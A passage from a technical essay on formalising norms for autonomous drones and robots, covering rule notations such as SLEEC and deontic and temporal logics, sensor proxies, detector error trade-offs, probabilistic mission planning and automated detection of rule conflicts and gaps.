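The formula agrees with the table in three of the four cases, but when it is hot and nobody is nearby, the formula requires the alarm and the table requires nothing. The translation makes the temperature clause an exception only to going home, whereas in SLEEC's own semantics it is an exception to the whole rule. In a footnote, Troquard and colleagues mention the other way of grouping the clauses. Two engineers could therefore implement Rule 4 from published definitions and build drones that behave differently. A sensible precaution is to write out a table like the one above for every rule with exceptions, ask the stakeholders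 to approve each row, and test the software against it.

The translation lets designers use standard logic software to work out what a drone must do in a given situation. Troquard and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. That may seldom matter in practice, because Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a machine to have tens of rules, not hundreds. It matters more in practice that the translation leaves out time, so it cannot represent Rule 2's two-second deadline.

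### What the experts could not express

Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five experts from fields including law, ethics, psychology and engineering to write rules for the drone and for a robot that helps people dress. The experts produced 13 rules for the drone and generally found the language intuitive, but had to change some rules to fit it.

SLEEC requires a time limit on every prohibition, because an unlimited one would disable a capability permanently. This is reasonable for a ban on flying home but awkward for several entries in the inventory, such as the duty to stay out of restricted zones.

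They also could not require two events in one response. One of their rules appears to work around this with a single event called `InformBystanderAndSprayWater`. The software cannot detect that this event involves spraying water, so another rule banning `SprayWater` near electrical equipment would not cover it.

The experts also had to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with exact times. This is less of a defect, since the drone needs a number anyway. But the rule writer chooses that number, so the inventory should record who chose it and why.

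### One norm in three other notations

Other notations can express things that SLEEC cannot. Take the norm "do not film people without warning them", with an exception for fires. In defeasible deontic logic, which combines the logic of duty with rules that have exceptions, a designer could write it like this:

- r₁: personNearby, ¬warned ⇒ [F] film
- r₂: fire ⇒ [P] film
- r₂ > r₁

[F] means forbidden, [P] permitted and [O] obligatory. The arrow ⇒ introduces a conclusion that another rule can defeat. The last line means that r₂ prevails when both rules apply. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reasoning works. To reach a conclusion, the software needs a rule that supports it. The software must also show that each rule for the opposite conclusion either does not apply or is defeated by a stronger rule.

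Without the last line, the software could not determine whether filming an unwarned person near a fire was forbidden or permitted. The designer would have to decide that case, but this is better than the result in standard deontic logic, where a conflict makes everything obligatory.

This notation handles exceptions particularly well. A designer could add a rule r₃ that forbids filming a school even during a fire, and rank it above r₂, without editing the existing rules. The notation can also state a permission, whereas SLEEC can only leave an action unrestricted. In *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, Yu and Lu (2024) warn that engineers can lose the distinction between what someone ought to do and what they may refrain from doing when they turn law into instructions. Their system for self-driving cars links each norm to a legal or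 ethical principle, so the software can give that principle as the reason one norm takes priority over another.

The basic form of defeasible deontic logic has no deadlines. For those, a designer can use a temporal logic, which describes how things may change over time. Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, use signal temporal logic to plan drone flights. In that notation, the filming norm could be:

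G((filming ∧ personNearby) → F[0,2] warned)

G means "at every moment of the flight". F[0,2] means "at some point in the next two seconds" and is unrelated to the [F] for "forbidden". Because the formula applies throughout the flight, it, unlike Rule 2, protects a person who walks into view after the camera has started. G can also express the permanent ban that the experts could not write: G ¬inRestrictedZone.

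A small change in a temporal formula can greatly change what the drone must do. Here, "warned" has to remain true after the alarm stops. If the designer wrote "alarmSounding" instead, the drone would have to sound its alarm at least every two seconds for as long as it filmed anyone. The designer can also make exceptions, for instance by adding "and there is no fire" to the condition, but has to edit the formula for each one.

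A violation metric also measures how badly a flight breaks a rule. Signal temporal logic provides one way to calculate this, because each formula has a *robustness* value, ρ, which is negative if the flight breaks the formula. Suppose a rule requires the drone to stay at least 10 metres from people. At each moment, ρ is the distance to the nearest person minus 10, and the value for the whole flight is the lowest of these. If the drone's closest approach is 7 metres, ρ is −3. The violation is the larger of 0 and −ρ, which here is 3 metres.

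Under that calculation only the worst moment counts, so a second at 7 metres scores the same as ten minutes. For filming, the duration and the number of people matter as well. A better metric might be:

V = Σ n(t) Δt

Here n(t) is the number of recognisable people the drone is filming without a warning at time t, and Δt is the length of each time step. Filming one pedestrian for three seconds gives a V of 3 person-seconds, while filming 20 children in a playground for ten minutes gives 12,000. A yes-or-no rule treats both as breaches. The metric helps a drone compare bad options, but it does not determine how much intrusion is acceptable or whether filming a child should count for more than filming an adult.

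### Duties that follow a breach

A *contrary-to-duty obligation* is a duty that applies after the drone has broken another rule. If the drone films someone without a warning, for example, it might have to delete the footage and notify the operator. Even hard constraints need such duties, because outside forces can make the drone break them. If a gust of wind pushes it into closed airspace, it should leave by the shortest safe route and report what happened.

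Standard deontic logic handles these duties badly because it cannot distinguish a good response to a breach from a bad one. Let f stand for "film someone without a warning" and d for "delete the footage". A designer might write the prohibition as O ¬f and the follow-up duty as O(f → d). In classical logic, ¬f implies f → x, whatever x is. In standard deontic logic, anything that follows from an obligation is also obligatory, so O ¬f implies O(f → x). If x is "publish the footage", the drone has an obligation to publish it if it films someone without a warning.

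In defeasible deontic logic, the designer can write the follow-up duty as a separate rule, such as filmedUnwarned ⇒ [O] deleteFootage, which applies only after a breach. Horner and colleagues also list "compensatory obligations", which make up for a breach, among the logic's concepts.

SLEEC's closest equivalent is "otherwise". Getir Yaman and colleagues use it in an extended version of Rule 2:

`when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds otherwise GoHome`

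The drone may be unable to sound the alarm because its loudspeaker is broken, or because another rule forbids a loud noise so close to a person. After two seconds without an alarm, it has to go home.

In the published semantics, "otherwise" applies only when the drone misses a deadline for a required event. A designer cannot use it to specify what the drone should do after breaking a ban such as Rule 3. Going home also counts as complying with the extended rule, so a drone with a broken loudspeaker could film one passer-by after another for two seconds each, fly home every time and never register a violation. To detect these incidents, the company needs to record each use of the fallback or measure the unwarned filming separately.

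### Language models as translators

According to Horner and colleagues, an experienced coder can translate only four or five pages of law into logic a day by hand. They tested whether language models could help, using part of an Australian consumer protection code for telecommunications companies. Experts had already translated this part into 52 rules.

In one of the best results, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on other parts of the code produced 45 rules, of which 36 (80%) fully matched one of the experts' rules. Those matches covered 69% of the experts' set. In this comparison, the models correctly labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition. A common mistake was to give a rule too many conditions, too few or the wrong ones. For a drone, a missing condition could turn a ban on filming people without a warning into a ban on filming them at all. The models also had trouble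 with cross-references between clauses, which are frequent in Regulation 2019/947.

These figures probably understate what language models can do now. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much more capable. The scoring also counted a correct rule as an error if the experts had left it out.

Even with better models, people will still disagree about the right translation. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. When they worked independently, only about 3% of their rules matched, even allowing for differences in wording. After they agreed on common terms, 26% to 53% matched. This is a good reason to agree on a drone's events and measures before writing rules, as SLEEC requires. Even then, a second person should translate the most important norms independently, since any differences will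 show where the text is open to interpretation.

Ping and colleagues obtained higher scores on a different task, training a small language model with half a billion parameters to translate plain-English instructions into signal temporal logic. The model produced exactly the right formula for 98.0% of the test instructions, compared with 45.2% without the extra training. The test was strict, because a single wrong time limit counted as a failure. But each instruction had one correct answer, unlike the GDPR's limit on collecting more data than is "necessary".

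*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) applies AI to that harder kind of text and has people verify the results. People who cannot read the formulas should also help check the firefighting drone's rules. A lawyer may not know what r₂ > r₁ means, but can judge whether the drone should be allowed to film a crowd without warning because the air temperature is 36 °C.

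## Connecting the rules to what the drone can sense

On a hot afternoon, the air around the warehouse can reach 36 °C with nothing on fire. Rule 4 normally sends the drone home if it starts filming with someone nearby, but above 35 °C it requires nothing, because its last exception uses high temperature as a sign of fire. The software would apply the rule as written, and the drone would stay and film passers-by for no good reason. The fault is in the measurement. Rule 4 depends on two measurements, `personNearby` and `temperature`.

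GSSI Robotics' *Firefighter Scenario*, a web page from Italy's Gran Sasso Science Institute, contains code for running the sample rules. In this code, `personNearby` is a true-or-false input with no distance, and `temperature` is one number between −5 and 50. A log on the page records a test in which someone is nearby, the temperature is 10 °C and the wind is strong. The software takes about 40 milliseconds to determine that the drone must go home. The code has no provision for handling incorrect inputs.

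### What counts as "nearby"

The sample rules use `personNearby` for two purposes. Rule 2 uses it to protect people from being filmed without a warning. Rule 4 uses it to avoid sounding an alarm beside someone, probably a firefighter. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a social concern. A designer who added a rule about injuries would need to give `personNearby` a third meaning.

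| Concern | A person is "nearby" if | What the drone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | The drone could hit them if it failed or drifted | Distance, height, speed and wind |
| Noise | The alarm would startle or hurt them | Distance and loudness |
| Filming | Someone could recognise them in the video | Size of the face in the picture |

To guard against injuries, a designer can use a minimum distance from an existing safety code. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) translates a safety code for model aircraft into logic rules, one of which forbids flying a powered model outdoors within 25 feet (7.6 metres) of anyone.

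That distance is of little use for judging whether filming intrudes on someone, because the lens matters as much as the distance. If a camera has W pixels across its picture and a viewing angle θ, a face of width w at distance d covers about wW / (2d tan(θ/2)) pixels. With 3,840 pixels, an 80-degree view and a face 16 cm wide, that is 37 pixels at 10 metres and fewer than 4 at 100 metres. With a tenfold zoom, the face at 100 metres also covers 37 pixels. A drone with a zoom lens can therefore intrude on someone far outside any sensible safety distance. The designer should replace `personNearby` with separate measures, such as `withinEarshot` and `recognisableInFrame`.

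### Air temperature as a proxy for fire

The 35 °C threshold causes false alarms in hot weather and misses a fire inside a closed warehouse in January, when the air outside may be no warmer than the 10 °C in the log. In that case Rule 4 would send the drone away from a real fire because someone was standing near it. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more fires. The declared range is also a problem because air close to flames can easily exceed 50 °C, and the developer has to decide what the software does with such a reading.

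The drone already carries a better instrument, a thermal camera. *WildFireVQA* (2026), a set of test questions about aerial images of wildfires, uses thermal images that record a temperature in degrees Celsius at every pixel. Software marks pixels hotter than a fixed threshold as active, then uses the drone's height and the camera's viewing angle to convert their number into an area on the ground. This prevents a fire from appearing smaller when the drone flies higher.

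A designer could use this method to replace "air above 35 °C" with "at least half a square metre of surface above 150 °C". Open flames would reach that temperature, but a metal roof in summer sunshine would not. The new proxy would still miss a fire behind a thick wall, because a thermal camera measures only surfaces. A large enough hot exhaust pipe would also trigger it.

Some models used to check a drone's software leave out sensor errors. In a description of a firefighting drone by RoboStar, a robotics group at the University of York, the event `fireDetected` occurs whenever the drone is within half a metre of a fire. This simplification is reasonable for finding mistakes in the program's logic, but the results apply to a real drone only to the extent that its sensor behaves like the perfect one in the model.

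### Counting the errors

A person detector usually gives each possible person a confidence score, and the designer chooses the score above which `personNearby` becomes true. Suppose the drone starts its camera 1,000 times in cool weather, and someone is nearby for 200 of them. The error rates below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Strict threshold (score above 0.7) | Sensitive threshold (score above 0.3) |
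|---|---|---|
| Misses a person who is there | 20% | 5% |
| Detects a person who is not there | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Wrongful filming | 200 × 20% = 40 | 200 × 5% = 10 |
| Needless returns | 800 × 2.5% = 20 | 800 × 12.5% = 100 |

"Wrongful filming" here means the drone stays and films someone when Rule 4 should have sent it home. The drone also sounds its alarm beside that person, because Rule 4 requires the alarm when the detector finds nobody. A needless return leaves the warehouse unwatched, possibly during a fire.

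The sensitive threshold prevents 30 cases of wrongful filming and causes 80 more needless returns, or about 2.7 returns for each case prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the site and on how the designer weighs privacy against the risk of abandoning a fire. On a busy street with someone nearby at 600 of the 1,000 starts, the sensitive threshold prevents 90 cases and causes only 40 more returns. On a quiet industrial estate with someone nearby at 40 starts, it prevents 6 cases and causes 96 more returns. A manufacturer that sets one threshold for every customer will get it wrong for some.

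Now suppose that 200 of the original 1,000 starts take place on hot days without a fire, with people nearby as often as before. Rule 4's temperature exception applies each time, so the drone stays and films in all 40 hot-day cases where someone is there. Adding the detector's misses on the other 800 starts gives 72 cases of wrongful filming with the strict threshold and 48 with the sensitive one. The temperature exception causes 40 of those 48, so replacing the thermometer would prevent far more wrongful filming than buying a better person detector.

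The drone could also check two frames before filming and assume a person is present if it detects one in either. If the errors were independent, the drone would then miss 4% of people (0.2²) at the strict threshold and falsely detect someone about 4.9% of the time. Both rates are lower than those at the sensitive threshold. But errors are rarely independent. For example, someone under a tree is hidden in both frames unless the drone moves between them.

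Average rates can also hide large differences between groups of people. The company should measure separately how often the detector misses children, people lying on the ground and people in heavy protective clothing, since a detector trained mostly on upright pedestrians may do worse on all three.

### Graded conditions

A sharp threshold treats someone at 9.9 metres differently from someone at 10.1. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, replace true-or-false conditions with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Their example is the care robot that keeps the curtains closed while its user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. The robot estimates distress in three steps:

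1. Membership functions convert age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature into degrees. A heart rate might be partly "medium" and partly "high".
2. Each fuzzy rule combines one label for each input, such as "old" and three "highs", and gives a distress level Dᵢ of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The rule's weight wᵢ is the lowest of its four degrees.
3. The robot calculates the weighted average, D* = Σ Dᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

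In the worked case, D* is 0.635, above the cut-off of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains. Assadi and Inverardi leave out the intermediate arithmetic and report no trial with a robot or a patient. Their method also requires a good deal of judgement in advance, because someone has to choose a distress level for each of the 81 combinations of labels.

The same method could estimate how much the firefighting drone's camera intrudes on a bystander. Let "near" be 1 up to 10 metres and fall linearly to 0 at 30 metres, and let "far" be 1 minus "near". At 15 metres, "near" is 0.75 and "far" is 0.25. Suppose the time the person has been in view counts as 0.6 "long" and 0.4 "short".

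| Rule | Intrusion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Near and long | 0.8 | min(0.75, 0.6) = 0.6 |
| Near and short | 0.5 | min(0.75, 0.4) = 0.4 |
| Far and long | 0.5 | min(0.25, 0.6) = 0.25 |
| Far and short | 0.2 | min(0.25, 0.4) = 0.25 |

The weighted average is 0.855 / 1.5 = 0.57, so with a cut-off of 0.6 the drone stays. At 13 metres the result is just over 0.60, and the drone goes home. The method combines the two considerations sensibly, but a two-metre difference still changes the decision because going home is all-or-nothing. Graded conditions would be more useful with graded responses. For example, the drone could lower the video's resolution at 0.4, tilt the camera away at 0.5 and leave at 0.6.

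Fuzzy logic does not correct for detector errors either. A degree of 0.5 means that someone is *somewhat* near, whereas a probability of 0.5 means that there may be nobody there. Assadi and Inverardi choose degrees over probabilities because, they argue, ethical terms are vague rather than random. Their argument is persuasive for "highly distressed". But `personNearby` is vague and the detector may also be wrong, and a score that mixed the two problems would be hard to interpret.

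### Maps of where flight is probably lawful

Probabilistic Mission Design, or ProMis, works with probabilities. For each point in an area, it calculates how likely a drone there would be to satisfy every rule at once. The first version, by Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2023), in *Mission Design for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs*, expresses simplified flight rules as a short program. Apart from registration and weight limits, a location is acceptable if:

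- the drone is over a park or close to a road, which for a primary road means within 15 metres;
- the pilot is within 500 metres in clear weather or 250 metres in fog, where fog has a probability of 0.1;
- the battery has enough charge for the drone to return.

The map may be wrong, especially if volunteers drew it. ProMis therefore makes many copies of the map, shifts the features in each by a random amount, and measures the distance from the drone to the nearest road in every copy. The mean and spread of these distances define a probability distribution.

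Suppose the distance to a primary road has a mean of 12 metres and a standard deviation of 3 metres. The chance that the distance is below 15 metres is 0.84. If the drone also has a 0.1 chance of being over a park, the first condition holds with probability 1 − (0.16 × 0.9) ≈ 0.86. At 300 metres from the pilot, the second condition holds only in clear weather, so its probability is 0.9. If the battery is charged enough, the location's score is 0.86 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77.

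For larger programs, the software lists every combination of facts that satisfies the rules, multiplies the probabilities within each combination and adds up the results:

P(rules satisfied at x) = Σᵤ Πₐ P(a = u(a))

Here u is one such combination, a is a single fact and u(a) is whether that fact is true or false in the combination.

Part of the uncertainty in the 0.77 comes from the map, which the drone may be unable to improve in flight. The rest is about fog, which the pilot can check by looking out of the window. Before take-off, the operator should replace every forecast that a simple check can settle with the result of that check.

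The published tests of ProMis on its own used calculated maps, not flights. In *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), Kohaut, Flade and colleagues generated 50 shifted maps of a square kilometre of Darmstadt, Germany, and applied one set of rules to a park, a bay, a road junction and a railway. They also added an image-recognition model that compares satellite pictures to find new buildings. It missed some construction sites but found a building that was not on the map. The 2023 paper left planning around bystanders to future work, and the 2025 paper mentions locating them as a possible use but does not test it.

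*Hybrid Many-Objective Optimization in Probabilistic Mission Design* (Kohaut, Hohmann and colleagues, 2025) covered a larger area, 13 by 13 kilometres of Paris. Its software planned routes that balanced invented but plausible airspace rules against noise, energy use, radio signal and risk of injury, then approved a route if the average probability of compliance along it exceeded a threshold. Switching from a standard to an expanded pilot's licence cut a measure of rejected routes from 0.384 to 0.075. Most of that improvement came from the rules themselves, since the program's expanded licence removes every restriction except the distance from government buildings and embassies.

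Averaging scores along the route is a weak test. If 95 of 100 waypoints score 0.99 and the other 5 score 0.10, the average is 0.95, and the route would pass a threshold of 0.9. At the study's 5-metre spacing, the drone would probably be breaking the rules for about 25 metres, perhaps over an embassy. For a hard constraint, the designer should test the lowest score on the route instead.

ProMis could improve the bystander rules by replacing the detector's yes-or-no answer with a probability. In the cool-weather example, the strict detector reports nobody on 820 occasions and is wrong on 40 of them, so "nobody nearby" means a 4.9% chance that someone is there. With the sensitive threshold, the chance is 1.4%. These percentages are only as accurate as the assumed error rates and the estimate of how often people are present. Kohaut and colleagues acknowledge that ProMis also depends on known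 error data, and say the calculation is still too slow for rapidly changing scenes. The Paris version also cannot express a sequence in time, such as Rule 2's two-second deadline.

### Allowing for the drone's own errors

A planned route may be lawful even if the drone can't follow it accurately. *The Constitutional Controller* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2025) adds to ProMis a learned estimate, called "self-doubt", of how far the drone will stray from its intended position.

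They flew a Crazyflie 2.1, a miniature quadcopter, through test patterns such as a figure of eight, and used a laser tracking system to measure where it went. A neural network learned how the position error varied with speed, heading and the settings of the flight controller. The software then averages the probability of compliance over the positions where the drone might really be:

P_θ(C | x, z) = ∫ P(C | x, z) δ(x | θ) dx

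C stands for the rules, x for the position, z for the sensor readings and θ for conditions such as speed. The function δ is the learned distribution of errors.

Suppose a route passes 20 cm from an obstacle and the rule requires at least 10 cm. If the drone's sideways error has a standard deviation of 2 cm at low speed, it will almost certainly comply. If the standard deviation rises to 10 cm at high speed, the probability of compliance, P, falls to 0.84. The planner adds a penalty of −α log P for each point on the route to its penalty for travel time. A larger α makes the planner more likely to choose a lower speed or a detour.

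The main experiment took place indoors among coloured blocks. The drone had to avoid flying over red blocks, keep its distance from yellow ones and stay below 0.8 metres per second over green ones. At each of three speeds, it flew 15 times with the new controller and 15 times with plain ProMis for comparison.

| Speed | Crashes with ProMis | Crashes with the Constitutional Controller |
|---|---|---|
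| 0.2 m/s | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 1.0 m/s | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

ProMis always chose the short central route and hit the yellow blocks at top speed. The Constitutional Controller switched to safer routes as the speed rose. When it could also choose its speed, it slowed down before the green blocks and sped up after them.

These results come from real flights, and the difference at top speed is too large to put down to chance. The test was small, though, and zero crashes in 15 flights is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 18% at the 95% confidence level. At 0.5 metres per second the extra caution prevented no crashes, since every ProMis flight succeeded too. Kohaut and colleagues suggest lowering α in such cases and note that each new source of uncertainty may need its own calibration. For the firefighting drone, that would mean test flights in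 gusts, in hot rising air and with a full water tank.

The experiment also used fixed blocks that the software had already located, and it included no bystanders. The planner can use self-doubt to judge how accurately the drone can keep 10 metres from a person, but this does not reduce the chance that the camera has missed the person altogether.

### Norms that no sensor measures

Some norms depend on facts that no instrument can record. Under recital 47 of the GDPR, a company relying on its legitimate interests has to consider what people can reasonably expect. For government searches, the usual test in American constitutional law comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967) and requires that the person actually expected privacy and that society accepts that expectation as reasonable. Someone sunbathing behind a garden fence and someone waiting at a bus stop may be equally far from the drone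 and fill the same number of pixels, yet have very different claims to be left alone.

Location is the most practical proxy. A map can mark gardens, schools and bedroom windows as places where the camera must stay off or point elsewhere. *SD-WISE* (2017) describes a drone that may record only while it flies over a set area and points at a set target. An onboard security chip confirms that nobody has altered the software or the position and movement readings.

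This proxy is also sometimes wrong. The map marks a pavement as public, so the proxy does not protect a person receiving first aid there, who has a strong reason not to appear in the video. It also protects disused gardens, where nobody needs protection. The company can reduce the harm by limiting the camera to the warehouse by default and leaving exceptions to a human operator. The inventory should also record what each proxy leaves out, so that a later engineer does not mistake "outside every marked garden" for "no privacy concern". If the gap between the proxy and the actual privacy concern is still too large, the developers may have to decide not to build that function, which Calinescu and colleagues' process allows.

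### Looking for people without filming them

Applying Rule 2 requires detecting whether anyone is nearby when the camera starts, but the drone may need a camera to do that. Blurring faces has the same difficulty, because the software has to detect a face before it can blur it.

One solution is to separate detection from recording. The drone can run its detector on board, delete each frame within a fraction of a second and pass only "true" or "false" to the rules, then start recording or transmitting after that check. This is much less intrusive than sending live video to an operator, though the GDPR may still apply, since the drone briefly processes pictures of recognisable people. The designer would have to define `CameraStart` as the start of recording or transmission and make sure no other program can read the temporary frames.

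The position check in *SD-WISE* can work without looking for people, but it doesn't protect someone who walks in front of the permitted target. A thermal camera is a reasonable compromise because it can often find a person without showing who it is. But it relies on a temperature difference between people and their surroundings, and human skin is usually around 33 to 35 °C. People can therefore blend into the background on a 35 °C day, so the company should measure the thermal detector's miss rate in hot weather separately. Hot days are also when Rule 4's temperature exception is most likely to apply without a fire.

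## Finding conflicts and gaps before the drone flies

Even with accurate sensors, a drone can behave wrongly if its rules are faulty. Suppose the firefighting drone gets another rule, which Getir Yaman and colleagues call RuleA. It requires the drone to fly home within a minute if the battery becomes critical while the air is below 25 °C. This conflicts with Rule 3, which bans flying home for five minutes after an alarm. A careful reader could find that conflict among five rules. But 21 rules form 210 pairs, and some faults involve more than two rules, so designers use software to search for them before the drone flies.

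### Four faults of a rule set

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the drone cannot obey every rule that applies | RuleA and Rule 3 |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would change nothing, because the other rules already require as much | Rule 1, since Rule 2 requires the same alarm within two seconds |
| Insufficiency | The drone can obey every rule and still cause a harm that the rules should prevent | Filming someone who walks into view after the camera has started |
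| Over-restrictiveness | The drone cannot carry out a legitimate task without breaking a rule | A ban on approaching anyone who has not agreed, which rules out helping an unconscious worker |

The last example adapts one from Calinescu and colleagues. Their care robot was not allowed to call the emergency services for a fallen person without that person's assent, which an unconscious person cannot give. They limited the ban to people who can respond, so the robot had to be given the ability to ask "Are you okay?" and check for an answer.

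Redundancy is the least dangerous fault, but if an engineer later changes the deadline in one of two overlapping rules and forgets the other, the drone has two different instructions for the same event.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines the faults in terms of runs. A run is a timed record of events and measures, and L(R) is the set of all runs that obey every rule in the set R.

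- Rule r is redundant if L(R without r) = L(R).
- R is insufficient against a harm c if at least one run in L(R) contains c.
- R is over-restrictive for a task p if no run in L(R) contains p.

They also distinguish two kinds of conflict. A rule is in *vacuous* conflict if no run in L(R) triggers it, so triggering it always leads to a breach. A *situational* conflict arises only in some circumstances. RuleA and Rule 3 are in situational conflict because a drone that has not sounded its alarm can obey both.

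### Comparing rules in pairs

Getir Yaman and colleagues' tool compares two rules at a time, using the timed process algebra tock-CSP and a model checker called FDR:

1. The tool translates each rule into a process. Each "tock" stands for one second.
2. It selects the pairs of rules that share an event. RuleA and Rule 3 share `GoHome`.
3. It combines the two processes so that a shared event can happen only when both allow it. Both processes use the same values for the measures.
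4. FDR searches the combined process for a deadlock, a state in which nothing more can happen, including the passage of time.
5. FDR then searches for a *timed* deadlock, in which time can pass but no other event can ever happen.
6. If the pair has no conflict, FDR compares the runs that each rule allows. If every run allowed by one rule also satisfies the other, the other is redundant.

For RuleA and Rule 3, FDR found this run:

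| Time | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The battery becomes critical at 20 °C | RuleA requires the drone to start home by 60 s |
| 13 s | The alarm sounds | Rule 3 forbids starting home until 313 s |
| 60 s | RuleA's deadline arrives | Deadlock |

The drone could have avoided this deadlock by leaving during the first 13 seconds. If the alarm comes first and the battery becomes critical less than four minutes later, the drone cannot avoid it, because RuleA's deadline expires before Rule 3's ban does.

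After reviewing their rules, the study's experts limited Rule 3 to alarms that sound while the battery is charged. This would only partly solve the problem with RuleA, because the software checks the battery when the alarm sounds. If the charge runs down 30 seconds later, the ban still applies. A more reliable solution would be to add a fallback to RuleA that lands the drone at an approved spot nearby if it has not started home within a minute.

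Timed deadlocks need more interpretation. In another of the study's examples, two rules respond to a critical battery when someone is nearby and the air is at 33 °C. One requires the drone to go home and the other requires it to trigger the alarm, both without a deadline. In this semantics, a rule that is waiting for its own response blocks the other events it mentions, so each rule blocks the other's response forever. A person might reasonably think the drone could do both, so the designer should ask whether the experts really disagree or whether the notation created the conflict.

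The pairwise method cannot detect a fault that depends on three or more rules. Suppose the drone must switch on a warning light as soon as the camera starts, and must make an announcement within 20 seconds of the light coming on. A third rule requiring an announcement within 30 seconds of the camera starting is then redundant, but comparing it with either of the other rules alone would not reveal this. The method also cannot test whether the rules are insufficient or over-restrictive, because its input does not include which harms to prevent or which tasks to allow.

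### Searching the whole rule set

Feng and colleagues' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, analyses all the rules together by satisfiability checking, which asks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. It works in five steps:

1. The tool turns each "unless" clause into an ordinary condition. Rule 4 becomes two rules, both limited to 35 °C or below: sound the alarm if nobody is nearby, and go home if somebody is.
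2. It translates the rules into first-order logic with times. Rule 2 becomes: for every camera start c with a person nearby, there is an alarm a such that time(c) ≤ time(a) ≤ time(c) + 2.
3. It adds a statement that depends on the fault it is testing for.
4. A solver searches for a run that makes every statement true.
5. If the solver finds a run, the tool can display it. If no run exists, the solver produces a proof, and the tool highlights the parts of the rules that the proof relies on.

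| Fault | The solver searches for a run that | The fault is present if |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Obeys every rule and triggers rule r | There is none |
| Redundancy | Obeys every other rule but breaks r | There is none |
| Insufficiency | Obeys every rule and contains the harm | There is one |
| Over-restrictiveness | Obeys every rule and contains the task | There is none |

Situational conflicts need a different search. The solver looks for the beginning of a run in which the drone has broken no rule so far but has just triggered a rule that its other duties already prevent it from following.

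Feng and colleagues tested the tool on 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, a self-driving car and a forest drone. Lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others had written the rules and reviewed them by hand. These rule writers co-authored the paper but did not develop the method. Despite the manual review, the tool found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 genuine insufficiencies, or gaps. It also reported six harms that the reviewers decided the rules did not need to prevent. Gaps outnumbered conflicts by almost two to one, and 60% of the repairs added a rule, so a team that checks only for contradictions would miss many of the problems.

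An insufficiency check covers only the harms that someone has listed. If nobody lists "hovering outside a bedroom window", the tool won't report that the rules allow it. Calinescu and colleagues say that deciding when a rule set is sufficient is an open problem, and they call for formal criteria for when to stop adding rules.

LEGOS-SLEEC can also be late in detecting a conflict. Take four rules:

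- P: when the battery becomes critical, start home within 5 minutes.
- Q: after an alarm, do not start home for 4 minutes.
- R: when a person appears, sound the alarm within 3 minutes.
- S: when the battery becomes critical, do not sound the alarm for 1 minute.

Suppose the alarm sounds at 0:00 and, one second later, the battery becomes critical and a person appears. Q forbids starting home until 4:00, and P requires it by 5:01. R and S together require another alarm between 1:01 and 3:01, which extends the ban past 5:01. From 0:01, the drone therefore cannot satisfy all four rules, even though there still seems to be time for both the alarm and the return. Feng and colleagues call this a *transitive* conflict and leave its detection to future work. Their method would report the clash between P and Q when the second alarm sounds, at least a minute after the conflict became unavoidable.

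Neither method accounts for physical limits. Suppose one rule requires the drone to keep spraying a confirmed fire, and another requires it to fly home when the battery is critical. The drone cannot do both, but the rules share no event, so the pairwise tool skips them and the solver treats the two actions as compatible. The designer has to add the incompatibility as a rule, for example by forbidding `SprayWater` for ten minutes after `GoHome`. Both methods also miss conflicts when experts use different names for the same action, such as `GoHome` and `ReturnToBase`, because the software treats the names as unrelated actions.

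### The forest drone's treaty rule

ASPEN is a design for a drone that finds and treats tree pests and diseases. Two technical and two non-technical stakeholders wrote its 15 numbered rules, some of which have several parts. LEGOS-SLEEC checked them in about 25 seconds and found three situational conflicts, one redundancy and five insufficiencies.

The Normative Requirements Repository's *ASPEN (Autonomous Systems for Forest Protection)* shows the rules along with the stakeholders' corrections. One conflict was between these two:

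- R4: `when PreparingDrone and onIndigenousLand then not DeployDrone unless landTreatyInPlace then DeployDrone`
- R13: `when PreparingDrone and (battery = low or storage = low or damages) then not DeployDrone`

On Indigenous land covered by a treaty, R4 requires the drone to take off. If the battery is low, R13 forbids it. The stakeholders merged the two rules and then revised the result:

| Version | Do not deploy if | Effect of a treaty |
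|---|---|---|
| R4b | The drone is on Indigenous land without a treaty, its battery or storage is low, or it is damaged | Requires deployment |
| R4bb | Any of the above applies, or flying conditions are dangerous | Only lifts the ban on flying over Indigenous land |

R4b removed the contradiction, but its "unless" clause still required deployment wherever a treaty existed, so a drone would have to take off even with a low battery. The clause as published has a stray "and", so a further condition may be missing. R4bb drops the clause, so a drone with a low battery stays on the ground even where a treaty exists.

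The conflict arose because the stakeholders wrote a permission as an obligation. A treaty may *allow* a drone to fly over the land, but R4 made the flight compulsory. The stakeholders could have avoided the conflict by ending R4 at `unless landTreatyInPlace`, with no response after it. R13 would then have applied as usual. A designer who finds a conflict should check for this mistake before deciding which rule matters more.

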